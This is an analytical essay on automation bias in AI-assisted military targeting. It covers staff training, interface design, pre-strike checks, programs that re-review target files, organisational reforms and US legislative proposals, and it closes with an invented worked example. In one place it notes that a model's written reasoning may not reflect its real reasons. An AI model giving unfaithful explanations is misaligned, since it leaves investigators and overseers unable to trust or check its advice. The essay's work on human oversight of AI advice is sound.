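Spending and losses alone can't distinguish shock from adaptation. AP put the cost of the Iran war at $44 billion or more by October, but even a force that adapts well will lose people and equipment. More informative signs are how long losses from one cause continue and whether staffs can keep working in the meantime. The thresholds here are judgements, but fixing them in advance makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

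| What to watch | Points to a shock | Points to ordinary adaptation | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from undetected drones | They continue for months | They become rare within weeks | No drone deaths after 1 March, on Trump's count |
| Cheap interceptors | Most exposed bases lack them a year after the first deaths | Most exposed bases have them by then | The Pentagon is expanding production; no public count by base |
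| Stocks of costly interceptors | Commanders leave important sites undefended | Production overtakes use | About half the Patriots used by June |
| Faults in new AI models | Staffs discover them during operations | Testers find them first | No published test results |
| Sudden loss of a model | Targeting stops, or its error rate jumps | Work continues, more slowly | Officials report no disruption; no independent measure |

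The evidence in the first row favours adaptation. Port Shuaiba shocked the unit, but the shock didn't spread to the whole force the way it did after the first days' losses in October 1973. The interceptor shortage is more worrying, because it would matter most in a war that hasn't started and an enemy can estimate it from published figures.

The last two rows are nearly empty, which isn't reassuring, because a fault in a targeting model would probably be secret, and a staff that never checks its results wouldn't know about it. If the Pentagon published the dates when each model became available on its networks and when testers finished with it, outsiders could see whether the gap was shrinking without learning what the tests found. A drill that switched off a model without warning would provide data for the last row. The staff could measure how many hours it took to get back to processing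 half its usual number of targets, and compare its error rate before and after the shutoff.

Another sign is how quickly the lessons of a failure reach other units at risk of another. The Army finished investigating Port Shuaiba in June and began briefing the families in mid-November. The unredacted parts of the report contain little about what to change, but the redacted pages may contain more, and commanders at other bases may have read them months ago. If they haven't, troops elsewhere could still be taking off their helmets whenever radar detects nothing.

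## What makes reliance on machine advice safer

Reminding staff that they are responsible for checking the machine is easy, but it doesn't seem to help much. Mosier, Skitka and Heers could not make professional pilots more careful this way. In a later study of hiring software, reminding people of their responsibility did not make them check the software's recommendations more thoroughly, but warning them that it could be wrong did.

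*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), which describes the hiring study, reviews 35 experiments with 19,774 participants. Eleven dealt with health care and only five with national security, so applying the results to a headquarters takes some guesswork. There is even less evidence for remedies that change a whole organisation, and much of it comes from accidents.

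### Training

Knowing the task seems to protect people from bad machine advice more reliably than knowing about AI does. In one experiment that Romeo and Conti review, 27 radiologists read mammograms with software that was sometimes wrong. When its advice was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. Experience helped, but even the most experienced were wrong more than half the time when the advice was bad.

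Errors of omission were about equally common in every group, so experience did not protect against them. In another experiment in the review, people had more trouble noticing a target the software had missed than spotting a false alarm. A course for targeting analysts should therefore include footage in which the software has missed something, as well as wrong labels to correct.

A short lesson about AI may even do harm. Horowitz and Kahn's survey suggested that people who know a little about AI are the most likely to switch to its answers, and an experiment with management consultants supports the same concern. The experiment, reported in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2023), found that on tasks that suited the model, AI use improved weaker performers' results by 43% and stronger performers' by 17%. *Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design*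 (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) cites these gains as evidence that training helps, but they were for AI users in general, trained or not.

The consultants also had a task that the model tended to get wrong. About 84% of those without AI solved it, compared with 70% of those with AI and 60% of those who had AI and a short lesson in using it. The lesson apparently helped people get more out of the model but didn't help them recognize when to doubt it.

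Practice with known errors looks more promising, though the order in which people see a system's strengths and weaknesses matters. In another experiment from the review, people who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more mistakes, while those who saw the weaknesses first made fewer mistakes but underrated it. A vendor's demonstration naturally starts with the strengths. An armed force could instead start its course with 50 real recommendations, ten of them wrong, and tell trainees after each one whether it was right.

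The course would have to be tested. Paying participants in the Wharton study and giving them immediate feedback made them better at spotting wrong advice, but Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which feedback on how well people's trust matched the system's accuracy did not help. Testing trainees before and after the course, on errors they had not seen, would show whether it works for a particular system.

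CSET recommends that operators involved in lethal operations pass an examination before they use decision-support software. This would take relatively little staff time. A two-week course for 2,000 targeting staff would take 20,000 working days, or about 90 person-years. One day of AI awareness training for all 100,000 Maven users would take five times as many working days and probably achieve less.

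### What the analyst sees

A label that reads "launcher, 91%" may mislead if the 91% comes from tests in clear weather. According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), Maven in early testing correctly identified tanks 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The current version is presumably much better, but an analyst would still want to know its accuracy in today's conditions, and the source and age of each piece of evidence. This information is easy to display once somebody has measured the accuracy and recorded the dates.

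But displaying information doesn't make people use it. One experiment in Romeo and Conti's review compared ordinary explanations and displays of uncertainty with three designs that interrupted users by making them ask for the advice, wait for it, or answer the question themselves before seeing it. All the designs worked about equally well when the advice was correct, but people followed wrong advice significantly less often with the designs that interrupted them.

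Participants disliked those designs because they took more effort, and they tended to perform worse with the designs they rated highly. An armed force that chooses its software by asking users what they like could therefore choose a version that makes their performance worse.

Asking for the user's judgment first also reduces overall accuracy. In a medical experiment, doctors who saw the advice first made better diagnoses overall but were more easily misled when it was wrong. Those who judged first sometimes clung to their own answer, and sometimes trusted the software too much after it agreed with them. Judging first therefore suits decisions in which a wrong strike is much worse than a missed target, but it would be a poor way to respond to a rocket warning.

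Looking at a picture before seeing the machine's advice takes little time. At one minute each, 1,000 targets would take about 17 hours, which two people could finish in one 12-hour shift. But people also need time after seeing the advice. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which giving people less time for the final decision made them stick more closely to the machine's answer. When the software ranks a list of 400 targets, nobody can rank them all unaided first, but a staff could rank a random 20 and compare its order with the software's.

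Engineers most often propose having the machine explain its advice, but the results are disappointing. When software marked the suspicious parts of a mammogram with a heat map, radiologists became more accurate if the software was right, but tended to find disease that wasn't there if it was wrong. They seem to have looked at the marked areas and neglected the rest. Other experiments found that complicated explanations overloaded people, while very simple ones left them especially vulnerable to wrong advice.

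An explanation is more useful if it makes the advice easy to check. When a system identifies a vehicle as a launcher, saying that it has a launcher's outline gives an analyst a reason to agree, but he can test the claim if the system links to the original frame and shows a picture of a water tanker from the same angle. Romeo and Conti likewise recommend explanations that prompt people to verify the advice themselves.

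*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of the bias, in which people follow a machine without consulting contrary evidence that is easy to reach, from a strong form, in which they know of the evidence and follow the machine anyway. Putting the evidence on the screen helps with the weak form, but an analyst who has seen it and still defers needs a colleague with the authority to stop him. The officers who reportedly bypassed alerts before the Minab strike showed neither form of the bias, since they overrode a machine's warning.

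### Checks before a strike

The Belgrade and Minab cases both suggest that the military should check every target against a source outside the target's file, such as a recent photograph, a public listing or someone who has been there. These sources can also be wrong, since an enemy can falsify a listing, but they are unlikely to contain the same errors as the military's records.

Targets based on old intelligence need a stronger safeguard than an alert that an officer can click away. The software could block any target whose use nobody had verified within, say, 90 days, and only a named senior officer could waive the block, by giving a written reason. If 400 of 1,000 files were out of date and each took half an hour to check, the work would take 200 hours, or one 12-hour shift for 17 people. A force under attack would need an exception for launchers about to fire. It would also need to monitor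 how often officers used the exception, because a block that they waive hundreds of times a day would be no more effective than an alert.

Limiting how many targets each reviewer handles would protect the time for these checks. Romeo and Conti's review links mental overload and short decision times to over-reliance, but gives no safe limit for a targeting cell, so a commander would have to choose one and adjust it by testing reviewers with planted errors.

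The number of reviewers needed is easier to estimate. Just Security quotes a sworn declaration by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer that work in Maven helped to deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours during the Iran war. If each reviewer had spent half an hour on each target and kept four hours of a 12-hour shift for breaks and other work, they could have reviewed up to 16 targets a day. The force would then have needed 32 reviewers, which seems manageable for a campaign of this size.

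Someone also has to be free to object. At a congressional hearing that Oliverio covered, the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". The person who presses it may lack the time, information or standing to refuse. A separate objector should be able to see the original evidence, pause a strike and report to a superior outside the targeting cell. After the inquiry into the Iraq war, Britain's Ministry of Defence published a handbook that tells staff anyone may challenge a plan and explains how to do so reasonably.

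Objectors can be wrong too. In 1976 the US government invited outside experts, known as Team B, to challenge the CIA's estimates of Soviet strength. Team B's estimates were more alarming and later proved largely exaggerated. An objector to a strike should therefore be able to delay it for a check but not block it indefinitely. Where the objector works also matters, because commanders can ignore a distant office, and someone who works inside the cell every day may come to think like its other members.

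The civilian harm teams did part of this job. According to Oliverio, the Pentagon's inspector general found in May that the wider programme had lost or reassigned staff, funding for its data platform had ended and its senior steering committee had stopped meeting. Restoring the teams would be the quickest way to get independent checks, since the Pentagon has already written the procedures and trained people to follow them.

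### Programs that check other programs

After the Minab strike, Palantir gave Maven a function that re-reviews the intelligence behind a target. It looks for facts that would rule the target out and flags inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, in the report published by the Los Angeles Times, that the function has already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but it comes from one unnamed source who gave no number, and nobody can judge how good the function is without knowing how many bad files it missed.

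An armed force could test the function by planting known errors in old files. Suppose 10 of 1,000 files are bad and the function catches eight, but also flags 5% of the good ones. Staff would get about 58 alerts, of which 50 would be false. At half an hour each, checking them would take 29 hours, compared with 500 hours to re-examine every file. The function would be well worth using as long as staff remembered that it had missed two bad files. The danger is that they would treat every file without an alert as verified.

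A second algorithm that reads the same data as the first can miss the same errors, as can a second reviewer who uses the same database. If every record lists a school as a barracks, neither algorithm will find a contradiction. A cruder program that compared the target list with a public map might catch the mistake.

Two language models may also share faults because they learned from much of the same text, so a staff that asks one to criticise the other should give the critic new evidence. AI tools that could strengthen civilian protection also remain underfunded and a low priority for the Pentagon, according to another article in Just Security.

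### Changes to the organisation

A supplier may replace a system's model after the system has passed its tests, so the earlier results may no longer apply. The Pentagon now wants new models in use within 30 days of release, so units need a test they can repeat quickly. They could keep a set of real cases, including every serious error they have found, and run it after each change. They would need to add new cases regularly to keep developers from fitting their models to the set. CSET recommends continuously certifying the unit as well as the software, which makes sense because a program that is safe with one crew can be dangerous with another.

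Error logs should record what people did as well as what the machine proposed. A useful entry would include the recommendation, the analyst's first judgment, the evidence he opened, how long he took, the decision and what investigators later learned. With enough entries, a commander could estimate how many of the machine's errors his staff catch and how much of its good advice they reject. The investigators' findings are the hardest to obtain, because someone has to investigate even the strikes that nobody has complained about.

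Militaries can learn the same lessons from near misses, without the deaths. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* describes a letter from Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons about a military interdiction that commanders reportedly called off. Intelligence distributed by Special Operations Command Pacific may have contained an AI-generated falsehood. The senators asked for an investigation by inspectors general, and nobody has independently established what happened. If the account is right, somebody caught the error in time, and other units would benefit from knowing how.

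People report such episodes only if doing so is safe for them. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation that gives pilots limited protection from penalties for unintentional violations. CSET proposes something similar for AI, with a "Responsible AI Officer" in each unit who would document flaws and user mistakes and report them up the chain of command. The role would probably achieve almost nothing if it went to an officer who already had three other jobs.

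Staffs should also practise without the software, for example on one day in every 20. The case for this rests mainly on Bainbridge's argument that skills fade without use and on the finding that people who know a task well are better at resisting bad advice. A trial comparing units with and without such practice would show whether one day in 20 is enough.

Silver and colleagues, four serving officers writing in the military journal *Joint Force Quarterly*, give the fullest account of how a headquarters might reorganise around AI. They adapt a management model with five parts: people, structure, processes, incentives, and leadership. They argue that an organisation that changes one part has to adjust the others. For example, training analysts to question an AI model achieves little if the general still promotes whoever produces the most targets.

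Their article, which contains no experiment, applies the model to military planning. It recommends moving decisions to lower levels, forming teams from several specialties and rewarding people who adopt the tools. It also describes aggregation, in which people and software decide independently and the organisation then combines their answers. This would preserve the value of a separate human judgment but would require doing the work twice.

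The officers are mainly concerned with getting the tools adopted, and they deliberately leave out ethics, trust and enemy interference with the software. They warn against over-reliance, but conclude that human judgment "must not become a brake on progress". In targeting, one of the main purposes of human judgment is to stop bad strikes. The officers also say that a general who distrusts AI products and makes his staff redo the work is a champion of the status quo. Without a record of the products' errors, we can't know whether he is one or has noticed that the products were wrong.

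The point about incentives still holds, and it fits Stephen Rosen's theory that innovation needs a promotion path. Finding a serious flaw in the software should help an officer get promoted. Commanders can begin now by praising analysts who stop bad strikes.

### The rules and their gap

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and last revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can exercise appropriate human judgment over the use of force. It doesn't cover software that only recommends a target. The law of war still applies, and commanders remain responsible for their strikes. But *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026) explains that the law sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain a force may use AI. Defense Secretary Hegseth's assurance that "humans make decisions" is therefore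 compatible with almost any amount of machine influence on those decisions.

In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending the directive to such software. They want a specific person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement, and human operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. They also call for logs, legal reviews like those for weapons, more testing, and training for operators and commanders.

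Most of these proposals seem sensible. The weakest is the plan to preserve the models' written reasoning so that investigators can explain the advice, because a model's stated reasons may not be the real ones. The plan acknowledges this and suggests that suppliers might have to provide faithful reasoning, but nobody can yet guarantee it. A log of the data the model used and the evidence the analyst opened would be more reliable.

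Senators have also been working on the gap, and introduced six bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Gillibrand Bill Puts a Human in the Loop* (2026) reports that Kirsten Gillibrand's bill covers "lethal targeting support" and would require a designated person with the practical ability to override the system. Adam Schiff's bill covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons and, according to MeriTalk, would require the Pentagon to record how it selected targets. Some advocates told Responsible Statecraft that exemptions could weaken such bills or make them ineffective.

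The House and Senate versions of the annual defence bill included parts of these proposals. Just Security sets out the main provisions as they stood in July.

| Provision | What it would require | Does it reach decision support? |
|---|---|---|
| Senate, section 1647 | Human responsibility for force, two levels of risk, realistic tests, training to question and override AI, a store of incident reports | Yes, if the AI is used in targeting |
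| Senate, section 1653 | A clear human chain of command for the use of force | Mainly weapons |
| House, section 1502 | A programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities | Yes |
| House, section 1524 | An updated Directive 3000.09 with rules on audits, testing, training and human intervention | Yes, explicitly |

Section 1524 would close the gap most directly because it names systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. A provision by Senator Mark Kelly, described in Small Wars Journal (2026), would instead write the existing directive into law. On its own, that would make the rules for weapons harder to repeal but not extend them to advice given to staffs.

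None of the Senate bills specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs, and Just Security notes that they don't address the pace of AI-enabled campaigns. A headquarters could therefore meet a requirement for human judgment with a 20-second review, like those the anonymous source described in Gaza.

Congress has not settled the final text. In late November, Defense Daily described work on the joint text as under way (*HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On 'Right To Repair' Reform*), and in early December it still treated part of the contents as uncertain (*Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*). Negotiators could drop or weaken any of the provisions in the table.

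The main objection to more review is that it slows decisions. Former military lawyers told Lyngaas that AI is greatly accelerating the cycle in which commanders observe, decide and act, and the side that completes the cycle faster has an advantage. If a rule made an air defence crew wait for a second opinion, the crew could respond too late and the people the rule was meant to protect could die.

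But the objection applies to how quickly a force can attack each target, not necessarily to how many it can attack in a day. An hour of review delays each attack by an hour, but it need not reduce the daily total if enough reviewers work in parallel. An hour's delay hardly matters for a building that has been on a list for years, but it is too long for a launcher that will drive away in ten minutes. Rules could therefore require the full set of checks for fixed sites and a shorter set for moving targets and self-defence. Section 1647's two levels of risk could allow something like this, though a sensible division would depend on urgency as well as danger.

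### One target, checked

Suppose software recommends attacking a walled building on the edge of a town as a rocket store, with 91% confidence. A language model's brief describes two confirming sources. In this invented case, the file has four faults:

- The long objects in the yard are irrigation pipes, but the program labelled them as rockets.
- The two sources in the brief both repeat one old report.
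- The coordinates belong to the house next door.
- The building used to be an army depot but has been a clinic for a year, and every military database still lists the depot.

| Check | Time | What it finds | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyst describes the picture before seeing the label | 2 minutes | The objects could be pipes | The clinic, if no sign is visible |
| Analyst opens the original sources | 5 minutes | There is only one source, and it is six years old | Whether the source is still right |
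| Program re-reviews the file and analyst reads the alerts | 3 minutes | The address and coordinates don't match | The clinic, because all the records agree |
| Second analyst consults a new image and a public map | 15 minutes | The building is a clinic | People sheltering out of sight |
| Civilian harm specialist maps who uses the area | 20 minutes | Patients stay overnight, and a family lives next door | Recent arrivals nobody has reported |
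| Commander hears any objection and decides | 5 minutes | The attack would serve no purpose | Facts that nobody has put in the file |

The checks take 50 minutes altogether. A real review would stop as soon as somebody found the clinic, so a sensible staff might consult the new image and the map earlier. The order matters because a hurried staff might respond to the alert by correcting the coordinates, then skip the outside sources. That would save 35 minutes and spare the house next door, but the missile would hit the clinic instead. Doubts about the pipes might not prevent this, because the old record would still list the building as a depot.

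Suppose the real rocket store is two streets away, under a roof the software has never flagged. None of the six checks would find it, because they all start from the building the software recommended. Somebody would have to search footage in which the software had marked nothing. If one analyst spent an hour of each shift searching a random sample of that footage, the staff would begin to learn how much the software misses.
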